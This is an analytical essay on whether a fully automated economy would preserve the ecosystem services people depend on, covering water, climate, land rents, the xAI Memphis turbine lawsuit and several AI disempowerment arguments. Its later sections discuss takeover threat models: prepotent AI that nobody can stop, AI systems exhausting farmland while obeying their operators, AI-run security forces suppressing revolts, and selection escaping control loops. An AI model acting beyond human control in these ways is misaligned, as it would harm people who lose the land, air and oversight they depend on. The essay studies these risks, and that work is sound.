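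TSMC's climate and nature report (2025) lists the ecosystem services its chip factories use: surface water, groundwater, steady river flow, water quality, climate regulation, protection from floods and storms, and clean, moving air. Dust storms and haze sometimes reach Taiwan and increase the load on cleanroom filters. Part of the entry on air concerns employees' health and comfort, and that part would not apply to factories without employees. The list does not include pollination, fisheries or fertile soil.

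These zeros seem to be contradicted by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, IPBES (2026), whose assessment of business and biodiversity found that every business depends on biodiversity. According to Eco Green News' *Every business depends on biodiversity, and every business impacts biodiversity* (2026), this includes companies that seem far removed from nature, because they rely directly or indirectly on services such as flood mitigation and water supply.

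The two findings are compatible, because flood mitigation and water supply need plants and healthy soil but not necessarily many species. Variety does have some practical value. In a long grassland experiment in Minnesota, plots with more species produced a steadier amount of plant matter from year to year. But the most varied plots had 16 planted species, while a single hectare of rainforest can have hundreds of tree species. An economy that needed only reliable ground cover would have little use for most of those species.

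### Ratings for an economy with human customers

All these ratings describe an economy that sells to people. ENCORE measures dependence per euro of output, and the value of output depends on what people will pay. If people stopped buying food and holidays while machines bought more copper, the same physical use of water would get a different rating.

Bekker and colleagues had little data on cultural services, so they gave a rating of "very high" to every activity that depends on them at all. As a result, railways get a 5 for visual amenity, the enjoyment of scenery, even though a driverless train carrying copper ore doesn't need scenery.

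Companies can also depend on nature indirectly, through their human customers. The Joint Research Centre found that service industries that depend very little on nature themselves can still be exposed through their customers. An accountant in a farming district, for example, loses work if the harvest fails. Companies that traded only with other automated companies would avoid much of this exposure, unless some of their customers still farmed.

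The ratings also assume present-day technology, as the African Natural Capital Alliance's *Materiality of potential dependencies* points out. New technology could raise or lower dependence. If engineered microbes made most plastics, for instance, industry would need a lot of sugar to feed them, and probably farmland to grow it. The ratings are therefore better evidence of which links exist now than of how strong they would be in an economy without people.

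### Twelve services

The table applies the two questions to a production chain that has no human workers or customers but otherwise uses roughly today's technology.

| Service | Does the chain use it? | Is a substitute cheaper than upkeep? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollination | No | – | Unused |
| Soil fertility for crops | Slightly, for wood and rubber | Yes, mostly | Nearly unused |
| Fisheries | No | – | Unused |
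| Disease control | No | – | Unused |
| Genetic resources for crops and medicine | Slightly, for rubber trees | Probably | Nearly unused |
| Recreation | No | – | Unused |
| Water purification | Yes | Usually | Replaceable |
| Timber and charcoal | Yes, in silicon furnaces | Probably | Replaceable |
| Climate regulation | Yes | Only in part | Costly to replace |
| River flow | Yes | Not for hydropower | Costly, but partly avoidable |
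| Flood and storm protection | Yes | At compact sites | Costly for spread-out networks |
| Erosion and dust control | Yes | Over small areas | Costly over large areas |

### Services the chain would barely use

An automated economy would not use fisheries or recreation, because mines and factories need neither. Disease control in this table means limiting human illness, for example when predators eat the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A company with no human workers would have no reason to pay for it.

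An automated economy might need pollination, because some silicon furnaces use charcoal from eucalyptus trees, and insects pollinate eucalyptus flowers. However, growers can plant cuttings instead of seeds, and large plantations often do.

The same plantations need fertile soil, but not much of it. The world makes roughly 4 million tonnes of silicon a year, excluding alloys. If charcoal supplied all the carbon, the furnaces would use about 17 million tonnes of wood a year. Fast-growing eucalyptus could supply that from about a million hectares, less than a thousandth of the world's cropland. Only about 4 per cent of silicon goes into semiconductors, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nature Positive* (2025), so chips would need about 40,000 hectares of plantation. A much larger industry would need more land, but it could also use coke or recycled carbon.

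Rubber is the best reason to think an automated economy would use genetic resources. The tyres of aircraft and mining lorries contain a lot of natural rubber because it resists heat and tearing better than most synthetic kinds. Nearly all of it comes from one species of tree, native to the Amazon and now grown mainly in Southeast Asia. A leaf blight ruined plantations in South America and could spread to Asia, so breeders look for resistance among the tree's wild relatives. However, chemists can make a synthetic rubber with almost the same structure at a higher price, and a seed bank can store the useful genes without the forest.

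Some copper mines also use living things. They trickle acid through heaps of crushed ore, where bacteria that live on iron and sulphur speed up the release of the copper. The bacteria need air, moisture and ore, but not nearby farmland or forest.

These exceptions are a few useful organisms, which an automated economy could keep in plantations, tanks and freezers. Its need for them would not protect the populations of wild insects and fish that people rely on for food.

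### Water

Although copper mining gets a rating of 5 for water purification, the service is replaceable because mines can pay for substitutes. Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, replaced its groundwater supply with desalinated seawater, which it pumps more than 3,000 metres uphill. Desalting and lifting a cubic metre takes about 15 kilowatt-hours, including pump losses. Each kilogram of copper requires 99 kilograms of raw material, according to the World Economic Forum. If each tonne of ore takes half a cubic metre of water, a tonne of copper needs about 50 cubic metres, and supplying that water takes about 750 kilowatt-hours. That much electricity costs less than $100 at typical industrial prices, while the copper sells for around $10,000 or more.

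Chip factories can afford substitutes even more easily. In 2021, Taiwan had its worst drought in half a century after a season in which no typhoon reached land. Reservoirs fell below 5 per cent of capacity, and the authorities told many chip factories to use up to 15 per cent less water. Ho reports that TSMC set aside NT$800 million for water trucks. This was 60 per cent over its emergency budget for trucks but about 0.05 per cent of its sales that year.

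The trucks brought water from elsewhere, so the company still depended on rivers and wells. Desalination can end that dependence. Ho writes that TSMC agreed in 2024 to buy 45,000 cubic centimetres of desalinated water a day, but that is only 45 litres, so the figure must be in cubic metres. Desalinating all of TSMC's intake, around 100 million cubic metres a year, would take about 350 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 1 per cent of the company's energy use.

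A chip company could therefore keep operating if the rivers that supply it ran dry, but farmers need far too much water to do the same. During the drought, Taiwan's government cut off irrigation to tens of thousands of hectares to save water for homes and factories.

Hydropower is different because the falling river is the source of energy. A cubic metre of water that drops 100 metres releases at most 0.27 kilowatt-hours, and desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes more than ten times as much, so an operator could not profitably replace a river's flow with desalinated water. The operator could switch to solar, wind or nuclear power, but hydropower supplies about a seventh of the world's electricity and replacing it would be expensive.

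It is less obvious that dam operators need forests. Wilson and Postel-Vinay give the usual view that plants help hold water in the ground and keep rain falling, but trees also take up water and release it into the air. When researchers cleared the trees from one of two similar valleys and compared the streams, the cleared valley usually sent more water downstream over the year, though the water often came in larger floods and carried more soil.

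The effect of deforestation on a river's flow depends on where the forest is cleared. Claudia Stickler and colleagues (2013) modelled the Xingu, a tributary of the Amazon with a large hydroelectric scheme. In their model, clearing 20 to 40 per cent of the forest in the river's basin increased the flow by 4 to 12 per cent. When they included forest loss across the Amazon region, less rain fell on the basin and the flow dropped by 6 to 36 per cent. A dam operator might therefore gain by clearing nearby forest but lose if others cleared forest across the region.

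### Climate, storms and soil

Climate regulation is the hardest entry to settle. Data centres can run in air that would kill people, and computer services are rated only 1. But solar and wind power are rated 5, copper mining 4 and gas power 3. River-cooled power stations have to cut output when the water is too warm or too low, and rising seas threaten coastal power stations and ports. James Lovelock, the scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis, thought that machines would keep the living world going because it cools the planet.

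Plants and soils on land take up about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a little under a third of what people emit. Machines can also remove carbon dioxide from the air, but running them now costs several times the $100 a tonne that developers hope to reach. Even at $100 a tonne, removing as much as plants and soils do would cost more than a trillion dollars a year.

Putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would be far cheaper. Estimates range from a few billion to tens of billions of dollars a year. The particles would offset warming without removing carbon dioxide, and temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying stopped. They would also change rainfall and slightly reduce the output of solar panels. This might be acceptable for a machine economy that only needed to limit the temperature and could keep spraying. The entry "costly to replace" is therefore well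 supported for carbon removal but doubtful for temperature control alone.

The best way to protect against floods depends on what is at risk. Companies can put valuable sites on high ground or behind walls. TSMC assessed its 30 factories and found that only the one in Nanjing was in an area of high flood risk. A power line or railway that crosses a flood plain for hundreds of kilometres is harder to wall off, and ports have to be by the sea. Mangroves, trees that grow in salt water along tropical coasts, lower a storm surge by roughly 5 to 50 centimetres for each kilometre of forest it crosses. They repair themselves and cost almost nothing to maintain, but they take up a lot of coast, so a wall may be cheaper where land is expensive.

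Holding soil in place is the hardest of plants' services to replace. If gravel costs $5 a square metre, covering a small yard is cheap, but covering the 1,000 square kilometres above a reservoir would cost $5 billion, and the gravel would eventually wash away. Without any cover, soil would wash into the reservoir and fill it. Dust from the bare soil would also block light from solar panels. Dust already reduces their output by around 3 or 4 per cent worldwide.

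For much of the twentieth century, Gibraltar collected its drinking water on a large sand slope covered with corrugated iron. Desalination made the slope unnecessary, so workers removed the iron sheets in the early 2000s and sowed local plants to stop the sand from moving. A machine economy might also use plants to hold soil in place over much of the land, but it would need only ground cover for this, not large animals or crops.

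### Would people run out of oxygen?

Oxygen is not among ENCORE's 25 ecosystem services, although plants and algae produce it. Leaving it out is reasonable because the atmosphere holds such a large reserve.

The air holds about 1.2 million gigatonnes of oxygen (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes). Living things contain about 550 gigatonnes of carbon, and soils contain about 3,000, counting deep layers and frozen ground. When this matter burns or rots, every 12 tonnes of carbon combine with 32 tonnes of oxygen:

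(550 + 3,000) × 32/12 ≈ 9,500 gigatonnes of oxygen

That is 0.8 per cent of the oxygen in the air. The hydrogen in the same matter would use a little more, bringing the loss to about 0.9 per cent. For a person breathing, the change would be like moving about 75 metres higher.

If all plants died, people would therefore starve long before they suffocated. The main remaining drain on oxygen would be the slow reaction of air with rocks and volcanic gases, which would take around two million years to use it up. Human breathing doesn't need to be counted separately, because it uses oxygen only to burn food, which is already included in the total.

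Industry would also struggle to deplete the oxygen as it does in Critch's story. Burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use roughly another 0.3 per cent. Lowering the air to 19.5 per cent oxygen, the minimum for an American workplace, would require removing about 90,000 gigatonnes of oxygen. Industry would have to combine it with something much more plentiful than wood or fuel, such as the iron in volcanic rock. That would take about 8 million gigatonnes of rock containing 10 per cent iron oxide. People now extract around 100 gigatonnes of materials a year, so extracting that much rock at the present rate would take 80,000 years. A vastly larger industry could do it faster, but by then people would probably have died from the heat, the loss of farmland or the lack of food.

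The carbon would matter much more than the oxygen. If 3,550 gigatonnes of it entered the air quickly, carbon dioxide would rise by nearly 1,700 parts per million before the oceans absorbed some. The total would be more than seven times the preindustrial level. At 3 °C of warming per doubling, a common central estimate, the planet would eventually warm by almost 9 °C. The carbon dioxide wouldn't poison anyone, since the crew of Biosphere 2 breathed about twice that concentration.

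### Harm from living things to machines

Living things also damage equipment, so a machine economy might gain by keeping them away from it. Microbes in cooling systems form a slime called biofilm, which slows the transfer of heat. In a power station's condenser, where cooling water absorbs heat from steam, a clean tube typically resists the flow of heat about as much as 0.2 millimetres of still water would. Biofilm is mostly water, so a film 0.1 millimetres thick increases that resistance by about half. Some microbes also speed up corrosion of the metal underneath.

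Larger organisms can stop a power station. In August 2025, jellyfish clogged the filters of the cooling-water pumps at Gravelines, a nuclear plant in northern France, and four reactors shut down. In June 2016, a monkey fell onto a transformer at a Kenyan hydroelectric station and set off a nationwide blackout. Trees cause outages more often. The 2003 blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada began in Ohio, where power lines touched overgrown trees and a software fault kept operators from noticing in time.

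Pollen and drifting seeds clog air filters and outdoor coolers in spring. Wildfires burn power lines and send smoke into the air intakes of data centres. A lifeless landscape would have no wildfires, since they need plants as fuel.

These losses give operators a reason to clear the land around their equipment, and American power companies already spend billions of dollars a year cutting back trees. But the losses are a poor reason to clear the rest of the planet. Jellyfish a hundred kilometres from the nearest intake do the operator no harm, and screening or chlorinating the intake water costs far less than clearing the sea of life. Microbes would be almost impossible to remove for good, because wind and water carry them everywhere and some live kilometres down in rock.

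Plants under solar panels keep the soil from washing away or blowing onto the glass, but tall ones would shade the panels and could catch fire. Many solar farm operators therefore sow grass and bring in sheep to keep it short, though a robot mower could also do this.

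## Why an unused service may not be maintained

An automated economy would have little reason to look after wild bees or fisheries, but that alone wouldn't make them disappear. Wolves and wild boar have done well around Chernobyl since people left, though nobody maintains the forest for them. Anyone who argues that a service will be lost because machines don't need it also has to explain what would damage the service and why nobody would prevent the damage.

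### Who pays for clean air

Suppose a gas-fired power station stands beside a town of 10,000 people. Its exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Equipment to remove most of them would cost the owner $2 million a year. Each resident would pay up to $300 a year for cleaner air, so together they value it at $3 million a year, more than the equipment costs.

The owner still has no financial reason to install it. The owner pays for gas and wages, while the residents suffer the asthma attacks and pay the doctors' bills that the smog causes. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who causes it.

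The residents could offer to pay for the equipment themselves, but clean air is a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who don't pay. Someone who contributes nothing gets the same air as someone who contributes $300, so many people will wait for others to pay. Towns usually rely on government to solve this problem, since it can tax everyone or order the owner to install the equipment. American power stations now emit less than a tenth of the sulphur dioxide they did in 1990, largely because of clean-air laws and the switch from coal to gas.

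Now suppose most of the residents lose their jobs and can afford only $100 each. The smog harms their lungs as much as before, but they can raise only $1 million, half the cost of the equipment. If the outcome depends on what people can pay, they will have to live with the smog. A law against the smog would protect them however poor they were, as long as the government enforced it.

### Neglect, pollution and conversion

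Neglect harms only services that need continuing work. An old forest needs no maintenance, but about a quarter of the Netherlands is below sea level, and much of its farmland would flood if the pumps stopped. Kulveit and colleagues describe the neglect of supply chains, which fixed costs could speed up. If a waterworks costs $10 million a year to run, 100,000 households can cover the cost by paying $100 each. If only 10,000 of them can pay, each has to pay $1,000, and some of those households will stop paying too.

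Pollution can ruin a service that would otherwise continue without maintenance. A river can clean itself of a little sewage, for example, but not of a smelter's waste. The polluter saves money by dumping the waste instead of treating it.

Conversion, or putting land to a different use, has reduced wildlife on land more than anything else has. As with the Catskill hills, it can remove even a service that someone uses, if another use of the land would earn enough.

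### The incentive argument

The case for expecting these losses in an automated economy has four premises:

1. Keeping an ecosystem service costs somebody money, effort or forgone profit, and the people or firms who benefit from the service are the ones who bear that cost.
2. Where production barely uses a service, those who benefit are people, and they support it as buyers, voters, owners and workers.
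3. Automation weakens people in some of these roles.
4. As people can pay less, less of the service survives.

The third premise is clearest for workers. An employer who needs healthy staff has a reason to care about their food and air, and staff can strike. Neither applies once machines do the work. People who lived on wages would also have less to spend as buyers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of the country's output pays for labour. If that pay disappeared and nothing replaced it, most households could buy very little.

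People could still vote, but their government would have less to fear from ignoring them, as is true of governments that live on oil revenue. Owners are the exception, because someone with shares in a robot company might become far richer. Automation would weaken people as owners only if machines, or a few other people, ended up with the property.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In "relative disempowerment", people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. The first can lead to the second if the prices of things in limited supply rise faster than people's incomes. Suppose a pensioner's income doubles while land rents rise tenfold. She can now afford a fifth as much land, or the food grown on it, as before. AI can't make more land, though it might make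 her entertainment almost free by producing films cheaply.

Critch and Krueger described a similar route in 2020. In their scenario, people set up autonomous companies in finance, logistics and manufacturing, perhaps to make them more efficient or transparent, and such companies later take on mining and forestry too. Critch and Krueger think the danger to human survival begins when the companies can sustain and expand the economy without people, who then have nothing to offer in trade, and not merely when machines do most of the trading. By the human fragility argument, the companies' waste and use of resources would then endanger people by default. Critch and Krueger allow for an exception if the leading companies agree to provide or permit something like welfare and environmental protection for reasons other than people's economic output.

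*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) illustrates the idea with a fictional scenario. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce in 2030 and soon become the main producers and consumers, as well as the majority of voters. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels, and pollution that harms only people increases in some places. People protest, but the robots outnumber them. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the end of farming.

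The story is meant as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Much of it depends on law, because the robots have wages, and in some countries votes, before the farmland is lost. They could get these only if human lawmakers granted them. The story also assumes that people installing solar panels can outbid farmers for land across most of the world, which is easier to check.

### Would solar panels outbid crops?

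They already do on some American farmland. In AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (2026), most of the farm managers surveyed in Illinois, one of the country's main maize-growing states, put the annual payment in new solar or wind leases at $1,000 to $1,999 an acre, and none reported less than $1,000. The survey doesn't separate solar from wind, but a farm lawyer quoted in AgWeb's *$4,500 Per Acre Plus a Signing Bonus?* gives nearly the same range for solar alone. The Illinois crop rents below come from Worrell, Tsay and Schnitkey (2026), in *Rents and Prices Outlook*, and the national average comes from Farm Policy News' *US cropland tops 6000 per acre for first time in 2026* (2026).

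| Use of the land | Dollars per acre per year | Dollars per hectare per year |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, US average | 160 | 400 |
| Crops, fair land in Illinois | 227 | 560 |
| Crops, excellent land in Illinois | 384 | 950 |
| New solar or wind lease in Illinois, most common range | 1,000–1,999 | 2,500–4,900 |

Even on excellent land, the lower end of the energy range is 2.6 times the crop rent. To match it, a farmer would need higher crop prices. The price at which a farmer breaks even is:

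Break-even price = (costs other than land + rent) ÷ yield

For maize grown in northern Illinois in 2027, Schnitkey and Paulson (2026) budget $293 an acre for land and $881 for other costs. Their break-even price of $4.91 a bushel (25.4 kilograms) implies a yield of about 239 bushels an acre. They expect maize to sell for $5, which leaves the farmer a small profit. If land instead cost $1,500 an acre, as in a typical energy lease, the break-even price would be (881 + 1,500) ÷ 239, or $9.96. Rents from $1,000 to $2,000 an acre would give break-even prices from $7.87 to $12.05. Maize would therefore have to sell for roughly twice the expected price for farmers to compete with a typical energy lease.

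Many people could afford that. An extra $5 a bushel is about 20 cents a kilogram, or $65 a year for someone who ate nothing but maize. For someone living on $3 a day, though, it would be 6 per cent of their income.

Illinois is still mostly farmland because a solar developer needs a customer and a nearby power line with spare capacity. The leases in the survey are for the minority of fields that qualify. If every landowner in the state offered land to developers, lease payments would fall. Losing a lot of farmland would also raise food prices and make farming more attractive again, but land would return to farming slowly because energy leases last 20 to 40 years.

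The amount of land is the bigger obstacle to Critch and Tsimerman's story. A hectare of solar farm produces about 100 kilowatts on average, roughly enough for one current AI rack. Generating all the electricity the world now uses, an average of about 3.6 terawatts, would take some 36 million hectares of panels, or about 2 per cent of the world's cropland. Covering all 1.6 billion hectares would produce more than 40 times as much electricity as the world now uses. If demand grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take over 120 years to reach that level, even with no panels on roofs or in deserts.

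At 30 per cent a year, it would take about 14 years. Some people expect growth that fast once machines can build more machines, and bidding for land could then become very unequal. If customers paid $3 an hour for each of the 72 chips in a GB300 rack, the rack would bring in about $1.9 million a year. Renting the land for its panels at $3,700 a hectare would take 0.2 per cent of that. At $100,000 a hectare, the rent would still take only about 5 per cent, but maize would have to sell for around $170 a bushel to cover the same rent. One person's maize for a year would then cost about $2,200, more than many of the world's people now live on. The price of computing would probably fall as racks multiplied, so this overstates what their owners could pay. But they could still bid far more than today's rents before land became a large part of their costs.

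### Gas turbines near Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, partly on gas turbines that it installed itself. The dispute over the turbines' exhaust is a real example of the situation with the power station and the town.

At the first site, xAI ran as many as 35 turbines that the civil rights organisation NAACP said had no permits. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) reported that data linked the site to surges in pollution in a historically Black part of the city. After the NAACP threatened to sue, xAI removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

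For its second data centre, xAI put turbines on trailers about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no air permits because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile". The NAACP sued in April 2026, when there were at least 27 turbines. Its complaint estimated that those 27 could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, an estimate the court hasn't ruled on. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reported 59 turbines by July, and by October there were 69.

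Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* notes that the Environmental Protection Agency said in January that such turbines were not exempt. But in June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, partly because the armed forces use xAI's software. Judge Debra Brown refused in October. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her reasoning that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments choose not to enforce the law. Later that month she ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources", according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The government asked for permission to appeal before she had decided whether to order xAI to stop using the turbines, as Setty (2026) reported at the end of November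 in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

The company now says it will remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). It is replacing them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant of 41 turbines. The state granted the plant's permit three weeks after the only public hearing. Permits normally require pollution controls, so each unit of electricity should cause less smog, but the residents will live next to a large power station for decades.

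The lawsuit could also make xAI pay for some of the externality. TecnoAndroid gives the maximum penalty as about €107,000 a day for each violation. A full year would come to about €39 million if the court counted one violation, which is small compared with the $20 billion that xAI says it is investing in Southaven, but the total would be about €2.7 billion if the court counted 69 turbines separately.

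xAI has treated water differently. In 2025 it was spending $80 million on a water recycling plant in Memphis, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. This fits the incentive argument, since data centres often use water for cooling but have little use for clean outdoor air. But xAI may also have wanted to please the city, and one company's choices are weak evidence for a general rule.

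Human managers and officials made these decisions, with no need for automation, and most of them don't live next to the turbines. The residents had little money to bargain with, so their main protection was the right to sue. That worked slowly, and the number of turbines more than doubled while the case was in court.

### Objections that depend on people keeping power

One objection to the third premise is that people may go on owning the machines. If they do, they would need only a small share of the world's income to keep its farms. Growing one person's wheat takes just under a tenth of a hectare. A typical energy lease pays $3,700 a hectare each year, so matching it would cost about $370 a year per person. For everyone alive, that is about $3 trillion a year, or 2 to 3 per cent of the world economy's current output. Farmers would have other costs, and people want more than wheat, but the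 share would still be modest.

This works only if the income reaches nearly everyone and keeps pace with rents. Ownership is now very unequal, and billions of people own almost nothing that would earn them income in an automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that government redistribution or a universal basic income could replace wages. Whether governments would provide either depends on politics.

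Governments can also keep land in farming no matter how much a data centre could pay for it. China has a national minimum of about 120 million hectares of farmland, and Italy banned most new ground-mounted solar panels on agricultural land in 2024. Such rules last as long as the government wants to keep them and can enforce them, and a government that relied on taxes from data centres might come under pressure to relax them.

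Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like Kulveit's underestimate this kind of resistance. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios watch their own decline almost passively, but in the past people have organised, sometimes violently, against the effects of new technology. His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters whose union fought for rules on AI in 2023. He expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ. He also suggests that fear of powerful AI might change how it develops before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

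The Memphis dispute supports Jedlička on one point, since the residents were not passive. His historical examples are less reassuring. He acknowledges that the Luddites had little lasting effect, and the British government put them down with soldiers. Strikes have worked better because employers need the strikers, but an automated company could keep operating without them. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that a state with AI-run security forces could contain a revolt, though Jedlička criticises them for assuming this without exploring the conflict.

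He doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. Some of the paths he describes still end in disempowerment, and he thinks a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades. His critique is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and worldwide. It also suggests that timing matters a great deal, because people have far more leverage while the economy still depends on them.

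### Objections that could hold without human power

The first premise assumes that only those who benefit from a service will pay for it. But people pay to protect giant pandas, which most of them will never see in the wild. AI systems that valued human life could pay for clean air without breathing it. This objection depends on people having power while they are building the systems, but it could still hold if they were later poor and had no votes.

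AI systems would need some concern for people outside the companies they serve, and would have to keep that concern when competing with systems that lack it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system do what its designers intend is not enough. An AI that faithfully served a solar company would lease as many fields as the company wanted, and a thousand such systems could use up a country's farmland without any of them disobeying. If one company's AI spent 5 per cent of its income on protecting farmland and its rival's spent nothing, the rival could charge less and grow faster, unless a law or an agreement bound them both.

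Preservation might also be cheap, which is an objection to the fourth premise. If the economy grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, a hundredth of today's share of spending would buy the same amount of protection. But the price of land would probably rise, because machines can't use protected land. An economy that had spread into space would give up the least by preserving the Earth, because the Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light.

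However, machines would not have a reason to preserve the conditions people need merely because doing so took few resources. In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, compared sparing the Earth its sunlight to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which is the same fraction of his wealth as the Earth's share of the Sun's light. The man could easily afford it, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. *Financing Nature* (2020) puts the cost of properly protecting the world's wild species at about 1 per cent of world output. People spend only a fraction of that, although most would say they want the species to survive. Machines would therefore still need to care about people to preserve them, but only slightly if doing so took almost no resources.

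A last objection is that, contrary to the second premise, machines might benefit from living things because species contain useful information. For example, a bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone supplied the heat-resistant enzyme that let laboratories copy DNA quickly. Biologists have named only about 2 million species, and there may be 8 million or more. Nobody can recover an unstudied species once it is extinct, so an economy that did a lot of research would have a reason to wait before clearing a forest, even if people had no say.

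But much of that information would fit in a small space. A human genome has about 3 billion letters and takes up less than a gigabyte. At a gigabyte each, the genomes of 10 million species would fit on about 330 large hard disks. A genome doesn't record how an animal behaves or how a forest works as a whole, so researchers might want to keep some living examples. A few reserves and frozen cells could supply those, and the same reasoning would justify preserving a few thousand people rather than the farmland that feeds billions.

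## Whether machines would keep the Earth habitable: three arguments

The incentive argument depends on rents, wages and laws, all of which could change. Some writers instead try to predict what machines would do to the Earth from the physical differences between machines and people. Critch and Krueger argue that most large changes to the Earth would be fatal to people. Forrest Landry goes further, arguing that self-maintaining machinery would eventually make such changes whatever its designers did. James Lovelock thought that machines would also need a cool planet and would help keep it cool.

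### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger apply their argument to what they call prepotent AI. Deploying a prepotent AI would change the Earth at least as much as all human activity has, including farming and industry, and people couldn't stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. Such an AI might do science and engineering better than all human experts together, or persuade governments to hand over their resources. It might also just multiply quickly, the way a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the animal's immune system can respond.

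The changes are not harmful by definition. The argument that they would be harmful starts from the many conditions people need at once. Machines can work where people can't, so they could go on changing the Earth after one of those conditions had failed. Each failure may be unlikely, but many are possible, and changes that nobody can stop have plenty of time to build up.

For example, if people need ten conditions and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If each has only a 1 per cent chance of failing, that figure falls to just under 10 per cent. The number of conditions therefore means little without the chance that each will fail, which Critch and Krueger don't estimate. The calculation also assumes that the conditions are independent, and many are not. Strong warming would overheat people, ruin crops and dry up rivers,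 so the conditions it threatens would tend to fail together.

### A random planet and the present Earth

Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI with an "arbitrarily generated planet", where people almost certainly couldn't live. They are right about planets, since nobody could breathe on any other planet in the solar system, and astronomers have found thousands around other stars without confirming breathable air on any of them.

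But an AI would start with the Earth rather than a planet picked at random. The Earth meets every human requirement, and the AI would inherit a production chain that people built for their own use. If it then altered the Earth without asking people, whether the planet stayed habitable would depend on what the AI changed and when it stopped, even if most possible planets are uninhabitable.

The Earth's current state protects people much more in some respects than in others. The air holds far more oxygen than industry could soon use up, but the margin for heat is much smaller, and a solar developer can take a field out of farming in a single season. Identifying the conditions with small margins and strong pressure on them is therefore more useful than counting conditions. In a growing machine economy, those would probably be temperature, farmland and fresh water for crops.

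The protection also weakens with time. People started from the same Earth and need it to stay habitable, yet they have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half since the industrial revolution. If machines kept changing the planet indefinitely and nothing held the changes within human limits, their starting point would matter less and less. In that case, the random planet would be a reasonable model of the distant future but a poor one of the first century.

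Critch and Krueger accept that people could improve the odds. In their final statement of the argument, the danger comes from deploying a prepotent AI "absent any effort to render it safe to humanity", and they decline to estimate how much effort would be enough. They mention research that points in opposite directions. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that serious accidents are normal in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Studies of "highly reliable organizations" suggest that people can run some dangerous systems for decades without a serious accident.

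The second body of research is only partly reassuring. A prepotent AI would have to remain safe for much longer than decades, and by definition nobody could shut it down after a near miss, as a well-run organisation can do with its equipment. Critch and Krueger call the attempt to build one an unnecessary risk and ask why people wouldn't build useful AI that they could still stop.

### Substrate-needs convergence

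Landry thinks no amount of effort would be enough. Remmelt Ellen explains Landry's reasoning in *The Control Problem* (Ellen, 2023). The argument concerns machinery that learns from experience and makes all its own parts without human help. A fully automated economy would count, even if it consisted of thousands of separate companies. A substrate is the material something is made of, which is mostly silicon and metal for computers, and carbon compounds and water for people.

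The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Machine parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep making new ones, and this takes conditions unlike those that people need.
2. The parts affect their surroundings in more ways than any control system can detect and correct.
3. Some of these side effects happen to help the parts that cause them to last longer or multiply.
4. Those parts become more common, and so do their side effects.
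5. The Earth drifts towards the conditions that machines need, until people can no longer live on it.

No person or machine has to plan this. Bacteria, for example, become resistant to an antibiotic because the ones it fails to kill leave more descendants. Ellen contrasts this process of selection with instrumental convergence, the better-known idea that an AI with almost any goal would seek money, power and computers because they are useful for most goals. An AI that sought none of these could still be part of a system that selection was changing.

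Landry estimates that the process would drive whole ecosystems extinct in less than 500 years. Ellen expects it to be much faster than biological evolution, partly because factories can copy hardware in days to months and new machines could reuse existing software. He gives no calculation for the 500-year figure.

### Can control keep up?

Ellen describes control as a loop in which the machinery must detect what is happening around it, model it, simulate what could happen next, compare the result with what its designers wanted, and act to correct any difference. Each stage loses something. Sensors miss some effects, models leave others out, and in a system like the weather a tiny error can soon become a large one. Ellen says these gaps compound. If each of the five stages dealt properly with 99 per cent of harmful effects, the whole loop would deal with 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, of them.

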